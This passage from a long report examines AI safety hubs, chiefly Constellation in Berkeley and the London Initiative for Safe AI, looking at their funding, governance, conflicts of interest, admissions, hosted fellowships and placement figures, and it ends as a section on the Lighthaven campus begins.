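A sensible safeguard would be to bar anyone with a desk in the building from deciding on its funding. An outside review before a large renewal would also help, since the people who know Constellation best are mostly those who benefit from it. Charities report on Form 990 whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy and whether they monitor compliance. Such a policy would bind only Constellation's own directors and staff, so the funder's employees would still need rules from their employer.

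Ross's earlier job at Coefficient Giving raises a weaker version of the same concern. The head of the hub used to work for its main donor, and some of the donor's staff have worked from the hub, which makes it harder for either side to judge the other impartially. People often move between funders and the organisations they fund, though, and her experience may help her understand what the funder needs to know.

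### Who gets a desk

Constellation hosts people from nonprofits, universities, companies, think tanks and government. The organisations in the office work mainly on technical safety, governance and forecasting, according to one call for applicants, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13*.

The testimonials on Constellation's website give a more concrete idea of who spends time there. They include one from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project (a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI), and one from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, wrote that Constellation was the only place where he had felt part of the kind of dedicated team he had always wanted to join. Constellation chose these people because they were enthusiastic, and they may not have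 permanent desks there.

Organisations and individual researchers can get ongoing access to Constellation, and others come for short visits. Constellation says only that both kinds of access are for "select individuals and teams" in AI safety. Founders can get access through the incubator, and fellows get a desk as part of their programme. Senior officials and executives attending a briefing may spend only a few hours in the building.

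Constellation's staff decide who gets in, and the institute has advertised a separate post for this side of its work, Sonara's *Program Manager, Hosting*. The staff ask applicants for a theory of change, which is arguably better than relying on their good standing, as Pace did at Lightcone and came to regret. A newcomer with no reputation can still explain how their work would reduce a risk. But staff have to decide whether the explanation is convincing, and they may trust it more when they have heard of the applicant or when it resembles what people in the building already believe. The other criterion, "fit", leaves even more to their judgement.

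The Visiting Fellowship is more open than the other routes for established researchers. Constellation invites anyone who works full-time on AI safety to apply, even if they are unsure whether they fit, and especially encourages women and people from underrepresented minorities. The programme is meant for people who have not spent much time in the office, especially those who live outside the Bay Area. This counteracts a hub's tendency to fill up with its members' friends. The full-time requirement is still hard to meet, because most people need a job or a grant in the field to do so.

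Someone who disagrees with the dominant views in the building might therefore have trouble getting regular access, even if nobody intends to exclude them. To show whether this happens, Constellation could publish how many organisations and individuals ask for a desk, how many it accepts and the reasons it gives those it turns down. It could also report how many members live on grants from its main funder. It could publish all of this without revealing the details of any individual application.

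### How many people use it

Constellation has published different numbers for the size of its community. It tells prospective visiting fellows that they can collaborate with over 100 researchers and experts, and it advertises the Astra Fellowship as offering access to a network of about 150. The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute* gives a weekly figure of over 200 people from dozens of organisations, while Legal Tech Roles' *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, an advertisement that expired on 30 May 2026, puts it at over 250.

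The numbers seem to count different groups, so they are compatible. The two lower ones count colleagues a fellow could meet and work with. The weekly totals cover everyone who uses the workspace during the week, probably including the fellows themselves and people who come for a single day. The increase from 200 to 250 may be real growth, but the figure of 200 also appeared in 2026, so Constellation may have updated some advertisements before others.

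A weekly total also overstates how many people are in the office on a given day. If everyone came in three days a week, the minimum for visiting fellows, 200 people a week would mean about 120 on an average weekday, and 250 would mean about 150. The daily number could be lower, since some people probably come in only once or twice a week.

The total over a year is much higher, because hundreds of other researchers come for shorter visits. The Lightcone Offices also had several times as many visitors as regular users. The regulars are probably more important to a fellow, who will see them at lunch every day for months.

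## Fellowships hosted at Constellation

In autumn 2026, four programmes had fellows due to work in Constellation's office at the same time. Constellation runs two of them, the Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Fellowship. Anthropic and OpenAI run the other two and rely on Constellation for desks and staff. A fifth group had spent the summer there on the Generator Residency, which prepares people for jobs other than research. The terms vary a lot, even among people who eat lunch at the same table:

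| Programme | Length | What the fellow gets | Where the fellow works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (from September 2026) | 5 months | $8,400 a month | At Constellation |
| Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months | Housing, travel and meals, but no stipend | At Constellation at least 3 days a week |
| Generator Residency | 11 weeks | $6,000 a month, housing and travel | At Constellation |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | In Berkeley or London, or remotely |
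| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Almost 5 months | A monthly stipend | At Constellation or remotely |

Anthropic's stipend works out at about $16,700 a month, twice what an Astra fellow gets for similar work.

### Astra's three rounds

In autumn 2023, Constellation announced Astra and an early version of the Visiting Fellowship in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program*. It planned for about 20 Astra fellows to work in Berkeley from 8 January to 1 April 2024. According to its *Visiting Fellows*, Constellation recommended the invited fellows to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, which decided to give them $15,000 each for ten weeks of independent research. Constellation did not pay them a stipend itself, but it provided housing, meals and transport within Berkeley. Advisers decided how often to see their fellows, and Constellation expected most of them to be in the office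 frequently.

Constellation then took more than a year to open a second round of Astra. When it relaunched the fellowship in August 2025, it advertised stays of three to six months. The main programme ran from 5 January to 31 March 2026, and an extension ran until the end of June, so fellows who didn't get the extension had less than three months to choose and finish a project. The third round, from September 2026 to February 2027, gives every fellow five months.

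The stipend for the third round is $42,000, or about $1,940 a week, compared with $1,500 a week in 2024. But the first fellows also had free housing, which Constellation does not list among its current benefits. After paying rent in Berkeley, a fellow today may be no better off. On the empirical (machine learning) stream, computing costs about $75,000 per fellow over five months, which is more than the stipend.

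The choice of mentors also shapes what fellows work on. Of the 11 mentors on the empirical stream, five work at Redwood Research, two at OpenAI, two at Truthful AI (a research group led by Owain Evans), one at Anthropic and one at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Constellation may have separated from Redwood legally, but Redwood still provides almost half of this stream's mentors. This need not be favouritism, since Redwood is in the same city and its researchers know the programme well. But it gives fellows interested in AI control more mentors to choose from than fellows who think control research is unpromising.

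Constellation tells Astra applicants that they don't need experience in AI safety, but for the strategy and governance stream it looks for people with "strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI", and some mentors also want a background in policy or technical work. Experienced applicants can propose a neglected problem and work on it without a mentor. Most people become familiar with these risks through courses, reading groups or earlier jobs in the field, so fellows on this stream probably arrive with many of the opinions and contacts that one might otherwise credit to the office.

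### The Visiting Fellowship

The first visiting researchers came for less than two months, from January to March 2024. Constellation now accepts a new cohort every quarter for longer stays. Nobody may stay for more than six months in any two years, so the fellowship cannot serve as permanent free office space.

Visiting fellows have no mentor and usually need an employer or a grant to pay them. Constellation says it may be able to arrange a paid residency or help find funding for someone who couldn't otherwise come. Without such help, the fellowship suits people whose employer can spare them for a few months, and it is hard to combine with an ordinary job elsewhere.

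The 2024 visitors had varied backgrounds. Sarah Schwettmann was a research scientist at MIT who studied the internal workings of AI models. Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer, spent her stay studying how liability and insurance could push developers to behave responsibly. Alan Chan, a doctoral student and governance researcher, worked on infrastructure to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) safer to use.

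Alex Mallen's case best shows what the fellowship might change. He was on the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, when he came to Constellation, and he now works on AI control at Redwood. In Constellation's *Programs*, he writes that without the fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved to the area long-term or got the job, "at least not within the year following Visiting Fellows". So he credits the programme with bringing the move forward, but leaves open whether he would have moved eventually.

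### The Generator Residency

Constellation ran the first Generator Residency with Kairos, which organises training programmes for newcomers to AI safety. It was for "generalists", people who might become programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff or founders. The organisers believed the field had become much better at producing researchers than people to run its organisations. They counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and roughly seven programmes for non-researchers, with about 300.

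The residency ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026. The organisers had planned for 15 to 30 people and took 27. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people at Constellation and writing project proposals, then carried out a project alone or in a small group, with a budget and advice from more experienced staff in the field.

The residents describe their own work in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field about their difficulties and started a course for them. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis planned an eight-day programme in Washington for 15 technical people who might want to work on policy. Chanden Climaco invited 40 leading competitive debaters to a weekend at Lighthaven, hoping it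 would convince them of the case for AI safety.

By a rough count, 20 of the 25 residents named in the post worked on projects to recruit, train or place other people. Exceptions include Matthew Kenney, who built tools for studying whether AI models have welfare, and Eliana Du, who was chief of staff to Nicole Ross at Constellation and helped with its search for a chief executive. The emphasis makes sense if the field lacks organisers. But a recruiting project succeeds only if the people it brings in go on to do something useful, and finding that out takes much longer than a summer.

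Bryan Sukidi, who worked at Kairos, was building Talent Commons, a directory where organisations can share information about applicants and participants who agree to it. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were helping to prepare an early pilot. The directory could change how people get into all of these programmes. Today, organisations share much of this information through private referrals and spreadsheets. With a shared directory, a recruiter could search for and find a good applicant who has no friends in Berkeley. But one programme's mistakes could also do more harm. If several employers rely on the same poor assessment, an applicant can no longer get a fresh judgement by applying somewhere else.

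Constellation also wants to host more founders. Sean Ahrens, a resident, spent the summer helping redesign its incubator. From January 2027, Constellation plans to host three to six founding teams for six months each. The teams would get desks, help with hiring and introductions to funders, and Constellation would take no share of the new organisations.

### What Constellation does for Anthropic and OpenAI

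Constellation says its research programmes team supports Anthropic and OpenAI fellows as well as its own Astra fellows. The two companies set the terms, provide mentors and fund their fellows. Constellation has a larger role in Anthropic's programme than in OpenAI's, judging by the companies' descriptions.

Anthropic introduced its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. Fellows would work full-time with its researchers but would not be its employees. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic offered $2,100 a week and said that an outside "talent partner" would employ the fellows. It has since shortened the programme to four months and raised the stipend to $3,850 a week. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the total stipend at a little more than $65,000. Computing adds about $15,000 a month, which brings the cost per fellow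 to around $125,000, excluding mentors and desks.

In early 2026, Anthropic called Constellation its "official recruiting partner". Constellation handled the applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. The interviews matter most because they give Constellation's staff some influence over who gets a start at a leading AI company. Anthropic's mentors presumably have a say too, since the process also matches fellows with mentors and projects.

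A few months later, Anthropic was offering five kinds of fellowship. Two of them, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine learning systems, can involve work on capabilities, meaning what AI models are able to do. Anthropic said that Constellation would support only the fellows working on safety and security, and that Anthropic would support those on capabilities projects itself. Everyone still applied through the same portal, which Constellation managed, but Anthropic was working on separating the applications.

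Habryka had worried that the Lightcone Offices were sending people to AI companies. At Constellation, recruiting for Anthropic became an official service, and for a time it included applicants for capabilities work. People who think Anthropic makes AI safer will see this as a sensible use of Constellation's experience in judging researchers, while those who share Habryka's doubts will find it worse than an informal introduction over lunch. Separating the applications would address the objection to recruiting capabilities fellows, but not the broader objection to helping Anthropic hire.

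Anthropic's fellows don't have to work at Constellation. Anthropic asks applicants whether they could come to Berkeley or London full-time or part-time, but it also accepts people who work remotely in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows must already have permission to work in the country where they will be, because Anthropic does not sponsor their visas. Astra fellows must come to Berkeley, but Constellation helps them with the visa process. A foreign researcher who wants to work in Berkeley may therefore find Astra easier to join, despite the lower pay.

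OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows can use a desk at Constellation or work remotely. OpenAI promises mentoring, computing support and a stipend, but gives the amount only in the application form. Each fellow should produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, by the end. OpenAI said it would review the applications itself, though questions about them go to an address at Constellation. The application deadline, 3 May, was the same as Astra's, and the two programmes cover almost the same months, so Constellation and OpenAI probably coordinated them.

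Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a fee for Constellation in its announcement. If they pay for recruiting, desks and research managers, Constellation earns money from companies whose conduct many of its members study or criticise. If they don't, Constellation's donors are subsidising two very rich companies. Either arrangement could be reasonable, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing which one applies.

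### A more crowded and more mixed office

Constellation now tells Astra applicants that they will have access to more than 300 weekly visitors, a higher number than in its other 2026 advertisements. The fellowships could account for some of the increase.

The fellowships have also changed the mix of people at Constellation. An office for established nonprofits now has a large group who will leave within half a year, many of whom are looking for a job. Anthropic wants fellows who would be interested in working for it full-time. Such a fellow has a reason to be careful about criticising Anthropic at lunch, especially as its mentors visit the workspace. But fellows at Constellation also meet people from Redwood and other nonprofits and may decide to work for one of them, which would be less likely if they worked at home or in Anthropic's own offices.

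Anthropic's fellows mainly use public models and tools, and OpenAI's get no access to its internal systems, so company secrecy doesn't stop them from discussing most of their work with others in the office. Their topics still partly reflect the companies' priorities. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentor. A fellow who wanted to study a question that embarrassed Anthropic would need a mentor there to agree, or would have to find another programme.

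### From an Astra project to AI 2027

The best-known project to come out of Astra is AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who were fellows in the first cohort, say they started working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. The three began writing a scenario during the programme. They later founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 in April 2025, a year after the fellowship ended.

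Lifland and Dean are now on Astra's list of mentors, along with two of their colleagues. In summer 2026, two years after some of its members had met their mentor through the hub as fellows, the AI Futures Project also had help from two Generator residents, Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran. They edited its next big publication, AI 2040: Plan A, checked some of the modelling by hand, and built software to track how people reacted online.

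Lifland and Dean make a fairly good case that Astra mattered, because they name a specific collaboration that began there. It's harder to say how much credit Astra deserves. The three shared an interest in forecasting AI and might have met within a year anyway in such a small field. Most of the time between the first draft and publication also came after the fellowship.

Michael Chen's path was probably more typical. During the fellowship he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and he joined its policy team immediately afterwards. He says Astra led directly to the job. The fellowship gave METR a long period to assess his work before hiring him.

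### What the placement figures can tell

Constellation reports that over 80% of the first Astra cohort work full-time in AI safety. If the cohort had 20 people, that means at least 17 of them, and one person changing jobs would move the figure by five percentage points. *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that 80% of the cohort got such jobs "after Astra", which would include anyone who had since left the field. Constellation's figure should exclude them if it is up to date.

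Constellation names seven employers of these fellows: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood, METR, and the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It doesn't say how many fellows went to each. Of seven former fellows whose jobs its website mentions, five work for nonprofits, including one at Constellation. One works at the UK AI Security Institute and one at Meta. Constellation chose most of them for their testimonials, so the proportions may be quite different in the full cohort.

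Anthropic has published several sets of figures, and they have become less impressive as the programme has grown:

| When Anthropic was recruiting | Fellows with papers | Fellows hired |
|---|---|---|
| For May and July 2026 | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" | Over 40% got a full-time offer |
| For late September 2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25 to 50% got a full-time offer |
| For January 2027 | Over 65% of fellows published work | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

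By the last of these updates, Anthropic had hosted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The lower share with papers doesn't necessarily mean that recent fellows did worse, because some may not have had time to publish. The last row also counts people who joined, and some people turn down offers. If 35% of 200 fellows had joined Anthropic, that would be 70 people, but the percentage covers only past cohorts, so the true number could be lower. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for fellows who worked at Constellation, in London or remotely. Comparing these groups would be a first step towards finding out whether the building makes a difference, though people who choose to come to Berkeley probably differ from those who stay at home.

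There is even less evidence about the other programmes. Most visiting fellows already work in AI safety, so a placement rate would mean little. The Generator organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within twelve months. OpenAI's first fellows don't finish until February 2027. Constellation's recruitment page doesn't give results for the second Astra cohort, and Constellation has not published acceptance rates for its programmes. Acceptance rates would be useful because a programme that takes only the strongest few applicants will have good results even if it teaches them nothing.

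Suppose Constellation looked up 20 people who narrowly missed a place in the first Astra cohort. If 12 of them now worked in AI safety, compared with 17 of the fellows, it would be reasonable to credit Astra with about five jobs. If 16 of them did, it would be reasonable to credit Astra with about one, even though the 80% figure would be the same.

Even those five jobs might not mean five more people working on AI safety. If METR had one opening and would otherwise have hired someone else, the fellowship changed who got the job but not the size of the field. This could still be valuable, since a manager who has watched someone work for months is likely to choose better than one who has read a CV and held two interviews. But a count of placements doesn't measure whether hiring improved.

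Constellation is well placed to make this comparison because it keeps the applications and could look up most of the applicants who nearly got in online in a few days. Talent Commons could make this easier, because the directory is meant to cover applicants as well as people who were accepted. The comparison would be imperfect, since selectors presumably had some reason for their choices, but it would be far more informative about Astra than another cohort's placement rate.

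## The London Initiative for Safe AI

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023, partly for people who could not or would not move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Astra, for example, requires its fellows to live in Berkeley for five months. LISA's founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, believed that London had plenty of researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but stayed out of the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture.

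### Why the founders chose London

The founders also wanted to be near the AI companies and the government. They described London as the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. Researchers could reach policymakers within half an hour, and the British government had hosted the first summit on AI safety and set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The summit took place two months after LISA opened, so it is a better explanation for LISA's hopes of growing than for its founding.

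MATS was probably a more immediate reason. It was already sending scholars to London for an extension, a further period of research after its main programme in Berkeley. British immigration rules were easier for them than American ones.

LISA's founders thought AI safety was losing people because many strong researchers finished MATS or a suitable doctorate and then could not find one of the field's few jobs. LISA would give them a desk and colleagues until they found a job or started their own organisation. Someone who would otherwise have gone back to ordinary software work might stay in the field for another year.

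Some of the residents who found jobs went to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Habryka had come to regret how many people the Lightcone Offices sent to AI companies, but LISA's founders saw safety jobs in industry as part of their mission.

LISA also responded to the worry that the new government institute made it unnecessary, saying that the institute tested the most advanced models while LISA was a place for fundamental research. Their work still overlapped, because Apollo Research, one of LISA's main tenants, also tested models and was a partner of the institute. But LISA still had a role, because a government institute cannot give a desk to every independent researcher.

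### Founders and advisers

Four of the six founding team members came from MATS, according to LISA's appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith were co-directors of MATS. Kidd had run an effective altruism student group in Australia for three years, and Smith had worked for Lightcone Infrastructure. Mike Brozowski had managed MATS's business operations in London, and Joe Murray had worked on operations there too. The other two were James Fox, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, and Nina Wolff-Ingham, an office manager with a background in hospitality.

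The five advisers all came from groups that used the office: Marius Hobbhahn from Apollo Research, Jessica Rumbelow from Leap Labs, Jamie Bernardi from BlueDot Impact, Henry Sleight from MATS and Callum McDougall from ARENA. In all, nine of the eleven people who set up or advised LISA had a tie to one of its tenants or programmes, six of them to a training programme.

This had practical advantages, because the founders knew what a visiting cohort needed and had some experience of choosing researchers. But the advisers also decided on new members, together with Fox and Brozowski, so an existing tenant could influence whether a competitor got a desk. As at Constellation, the selectors might also find familiar kinds of research more convincing.

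The founders were aware of this danger and promised to support a wide range of approaches, partly because nobody knew which would work. They expected some of the residents' ideas to fail. But most residents needed a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and LISA sometimes asked MATS mentors for their opinion. This made it harder to get the variety the founders wanted.

One commenter on the EA Forum liked the planned mix of 70% technical and 30% other researchers, but thought LISA would need more policy people to reach the government. Fox and colleagues replied that the split was not rigid and that they would judge each application separately. Another commenter objected that the plan for making AI safer had no dates and that its last steps all depended on one route working.

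### The building and its tenants

LISA's first office was in Techspace, a serviced office building on Commercial Road in east London. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a profile based on company records, gives the address. Lightcone had also started in a coworking company's rooms.

Fox and colleagues said in their reply on the EA Forum that they would probably move to the Old Street and Shoreditch area, which is close to the technology companies at King's Cross and to trains for Cambridge. By November 2024 LISA was advertising for someone to run its front desk near Old Street from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. The office is now at 25 Holywell Row.

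The founders budgeted for a space for 120 researchers. They expected many members to use it only occasionally, such as American researchers on short visits or British experts who wanted a desk once or twice a week. Affiliate members could attend talks and workshops without having a desk, and a limited number of short-term visitors could work there for free.

LISA's first tenants were Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot. It has also hosted the MATS extension, ARENA, LASR Labs and PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences. By February 2025, LISA was also hosting Pivotal's fellowship and Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. Individual researchers in the office had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

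Tenants' departures are harder to trace than their arrivals. LISA omitted Leap Labs from a list of tenants in February 2025 but included it again on its strategy page that spring. Both lists gave only examples, so a missing name is weak evidence that a tenant has moved out.

The clearest example of an organisation based at LISA in 2026 is LASR Labs, whose fellows have desks there. According to LISA's calendar, BlueDot helped organise two hackathons in the building that spring, and an Apollo researcher agreed to speak at another event there. Both organisations still had links with LISA, but neither needed to rent a desk to take part in these events. A dated list of arrivals and departures would be more useful, because it would show whether small organisations outgrow the office, close down or leave for somewhere better.

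### What the office costs and who pays

In its Manifund appeal, LISA offered donors three versions of its budget for the next year:

| Version | Cost per year | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1.22 million | Staff and minimal office functions for 120 researchers |
| Core | $2.28 million | The same, plus cheaper desks for individuals and new organisations |
| Core and fellowships | $3.74 million | The same, plus ten research fellows |

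The basic version costs about $10,000 per researcher, but only if the office is full. The core version costs $19,000 per researcher, slightly more than the Lightcone Offices cost per regular user over the whole time they were open. The higher figure is probably closer to the true cost of a desk when the user pays little or nothing. At $100,000 each, the ten fellowships account for only $1 million of the $1.46 million difference between the last two versions.

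The fellowships were meant for people who had already done good research, for example at MATS or Astra. Fellows would meet Fox, the research director, every two weeks and report on their progress every three months. This would have given LISA much more say over their work than it has over its tenants' work.

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months. Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants, so the team that had just closed one shared office was soon helping to fund another. Open Philanthropy then became the main known donor, with four grants in all:

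| Amount | Purpose | Award date |
|---|---|---|
| $237,000 | General support | Possibly November 2023 |
| £640,000 over two years | The office | Uncertain, November 2023 or later |
| £563,600 | General support | Probably July 2024 |
| £1,268,000 | General support | March 2025 |

The order of the first two grants is a guess. When Open Philanthropy gave the £563,600, it mentioned earlier support from November 2023, which could be either the $237,000 from its budget for AI risk or the £640,000 for the office. The $237,000 seems more likely, because LISA's appeal described only its first six months as funded, which would be odd if it already had a two-year grant. The £563,600 probably dates from July 2024, because Open Philanthropy mentioned support from that month when it announced the March 2025 grant.

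The four grants totaled about $3.44 million, roughly 15% of what Open Philanthropy gave Constellation. They would have covered almost three years of LISA's basic budget or a year and a half of its core budget. The March 2025 grant was enough for about eight months of the core budget at the exchange rate LISA used.

The contribution from tenants is much harder to estimate, because LISA's company accounts to June 2024 don't report turnover. According to Endole, LISA had £25,770 in the bank on 30 June 2024, enough for about ten days of spending at the rate of its basic budget.

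LISA was solvent. It had about £491,000 in other assets and owed about £214,000, leaving net assets of £303,040. An organisation that was waiting for a grant or had just paid a deposit on a new office might be in the same position. Still, if most of LISA's money comes from one funder, a late payment could soon become a problem for everyone in the building.

As a charity, LISA will have to publish more financial information. Charities of its size normally report donations separately from the income they earn through their work, and they disclose transactions with trustees and related organisations. In spring 2026 the charity register still listed LISA as "recently registered", probably because its first annual return was not yet due. Once it files full accounts, outsiders should be able to see how much the office depends on donations.

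### Trustees and charity law

LISA started as a company limited by guarantee, a form that many British nonprofits use because it has no shareholders. The company adopted new articles on 25 July 2024, and Fox, Brozowski and Smith resigned as directors the same day. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered it on 14 January 2025, according to the commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

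Two of the resignations fit a rule of English charity law. Trustees usually serve unpaid and may not profit from their position unless the charity's articles, the law or the Charity Commission allows it. Fox and Brozowski ran LISA day to day, so keeping them on the board would have needed such permission. Smith was unpaid, so the rule doesn't explain why he left. His departure reduced the number of MATS directors on the board from two to one.

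The board now has six trustees. Charles Ciumei, a King's Counsel (a senior barrister), chairs it. The others are Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman, Andrew Sutton and Connor Campbell, who joined on 19 March 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

Kidd has the clearest conflict of interest, because LISA hosts part of the programme he helps run. If the board discussed what MATS should pay or whether it should have more desks, he would have duties to both sides. He can legally be a trustee, but he must declare the conflict and act only in LISA's interest when he makes decisions for it. The Commission expects a trustee in this position to leave the discussion and not vote, and the board to record how it handled the conflict. Five other trustees can decide without him, so the conflict should be manageable.

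His work for Manifund could raise a similar problem. He was one of the people the site gives a budget for grants, and LISA was asking for money there. He would have needed to stay out of any decision to give LISA part of that budget.

Gleave, by contrast, is chief executive of FAR.AI, according to its *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), and FAR.AI runs its own hub in Berkeley, FAR Labs. FAR Labs is too far away to compete with LISA for most tenants, but the two could compete for the same grant. On the other hand, few people know more than Gleave about running this kind of office, and a board made up only of outsiders would lack that experience.

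The advisory board needs separate rules. Advising a charity doesn't make someone a trustee, so the duties of trustees don't automatically apply to advisers. LISA could still reasonably ask them to declare their interests, especially before they comment on an application from a competitor.

In early 2025, LISA advertised for its first chief executive, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. The chief executive would lead five full-time staff, coordinate admissions, look for more donors and report to the trustees. A reader on LessWrong asked why LISA wanted a chief executive after managing without one. LISA's new status may be part of the reason, since a board can more easily hold one person responsible than two directors with separate jobs. Putting one person in charge of admissions could also reduce the influence of existing tenants, if the chief executive has no ties to them.

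#### What the charity is for

LISA has two official purposes. It must advance education in AI safety for the public benefit, which includes doing research and publishing useful results. It must also help protect public safety and health by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI.

The first purpose limits how the charity may try to influence people. English law distinguishes education from persuading people of a conclusion fixed in advance, and LISA's purposes commit it to contributing to public debate in a "broad and diverse way". LISA can host talks by people with strong opinions, but its programme as a whole has to leave room for other views. When it advertised for a chief executive, it asked for experience of running a "non-partisan space" for debate. Constellation, by contrast, once looked for someone to deliberately shape norms and values. A British charity may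 do some of that too, but it must be able to defend it as education.

The public benefit rule also applies to discounted desk space. A charity may help a private company if doing so serves the charity's purposes and the company's gain is incidental. Low rent is fairly easy to justify for a start-up that publishes safety research, but would be harder to justify for one that keeps its results secret.

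### What a cohort gets from the office

A programme that rents space at LISA gets desks, meeting rooms and other basics that would be tedious to arrange for only a few months' use. According to LISA's offer to programmes, fellows can also join a weekly breakfast club, lunchtime talks and groups that discuss new papers. This probably saves a small organiser several weeks of work per cohort.

Being in London also makes it easier for fellows to meet their supervisors in person. LASR Labs usually finds its supervisors at Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and leading British universities. Its winter 2026 round had six, on topics such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested. A programme in another London office would have most of this advantage too.

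The more specific benefit is the contacts fellows make in the building. In LISA's testimonials, Sleight wrote that one scholar from the fourth MATS extension had accepted a job at a member organisation. Several others had started research projects with LISA members they had not worked closely with before, as far as he knew. He thought the extension would have been impossible without LISA. That may be true of the particular arrangement, since MATS had only one team member in London. But MATS could presumably have rented desks elsewhere, though its scholars would have missed some of these contacts.

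McDougall described a similar effect on ARENA's second cohort, which shared offices with MATS scholars and other alignment organisations. He believed the talks and discussions helped participants form their own views on alignment and make useful connections. Several went on to work at organisations including Apollo and Leap Labs. Nearly 400 people applied for the third round, in early 2024, so ARENA could choose participants who were already likely to do well.

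BlueDot once needed extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the British government, and found them through the LISA office. It was also working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and liked being able to talk to safety researchers directly.

These specific examples from people who were there are more informative than general praise. But Sleight and McDougall both advised LISA, and neither gave the size of the group he was describing. One job among ten scholars would be much more impressive than one among fifty. A survey would be more convincing if it asked every participant to name the people they had met through the office and still worked with six months later, since a high score for the venue alone could just reflect good food.

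LISA's list of research papers warrants even more caution. Its Manifund appeal listed five papers with authors who mainly worked from its offices, including *The Reversal Curse*, which found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". All five came out in September or early October 2023, within about five weeks of LISA's opening, so their authors must have done most of the research before it opened. The papers are good evidence that LISA attracted capable people, but they provide very little evidence about whether the office made those people more productive.

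### Talks, dinners and mixers

LISA also runs events for people who don't work there, some of which bring together fellows from different cities. At LISA's *Dine & Align*, 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes, ERA and AIxBiosecurity, were due to come for dinner and discuss their projects. LISA planned the seating to help people meet someone new. The event page showed 61 guests, so if all the fellows came, about half the guests were from the Cambridge programmes.

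Other evenings are for people who have not yet joined the field. LISA gave priority to professionals outside AI safety at *How can I make AI go well?*, a mixer with short talks and speed networking. The talks covered the gaps in the field and why experienced generalists could help fill them. Such an event is an easy way for someone to find out whether they might want to change careers. It is also a recruitment event, and people who tried the field and left, who could best describe its drawbacks, are unlikely to attend.

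Several events followed EA Global, the main conference of the effective altruism movement, when it came to London in May 2026. LISA invited William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, for a fireside chat with Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer and a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. 127 people signed up. LISA also helped Catherine Tran and others organise *Reflect & Connect*, a morning for conference visitors who worked in AI safety, who were invited to lunch at the office afterwards. The guest list had 55 people. The hub is clearly comfortable with effective altruism, although people who attend its talks do not necessarily belong to the movement.

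LISA's calendar also covered many other subjects. Tyler Tracy spoke about automating research on AI control, and one hackathon was about making online content on AI risk. At an event called *If AI safety achieves one thing before 2027, what should it be?*, seven speakers had five minutes each. They came from organisations including BlueDot, Apollo, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Forethought (MacAskill's research group). The question left them free to disagree about priorities, but a visitor who doubted that the field had anything urgent to achieve would have had to raise that in the discussion.

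### The other London office

Arcadia Impact has run a separate coworking office for London's effective altruists. Its operators said that most of its users came as individuals, who either worked independently or were the only person there from their organisation, while LISA hosted whole organisations and training programmes. Arcadia's office also covered causes other than AI safety. The operators expected that both offices would accept some of the same people, and a few people had signed up for both.

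Arcadia's events were for students and young professionals who had not yet come across the arguments about AI safety or met the community, while LISA concentrated on people already doing relevant research. LISA's mixer for professionals suggests that this difference has since narrowed.

Arcadia has also moved closer to LISA's focus on AI safety. In spring 2026 Arcadia Impact described itself as a charity that works to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and LASR Labs is one of its main programmes. The operators had said that the two organisations had no official connection and had never worked on a project together, but Arcadia's best-known fellows now do their research at LISA. A student could therefore hear about AI safety at an Arcadia event, join LASR Labs a few years later and work at LISA's office in Holywell Row.

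## Lighthaven: a residential campus used by fellowship programmes

Lighthaven is a former hotel in Berkeley where fellows could sleep a short walk from their desks, whereas fellows at LISA or Constellation go home in the evening. Lightcone Infrastructure bought the property with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk. Lightcone renovated the buildings and opened the campus for bookings after closing its earlier offices.

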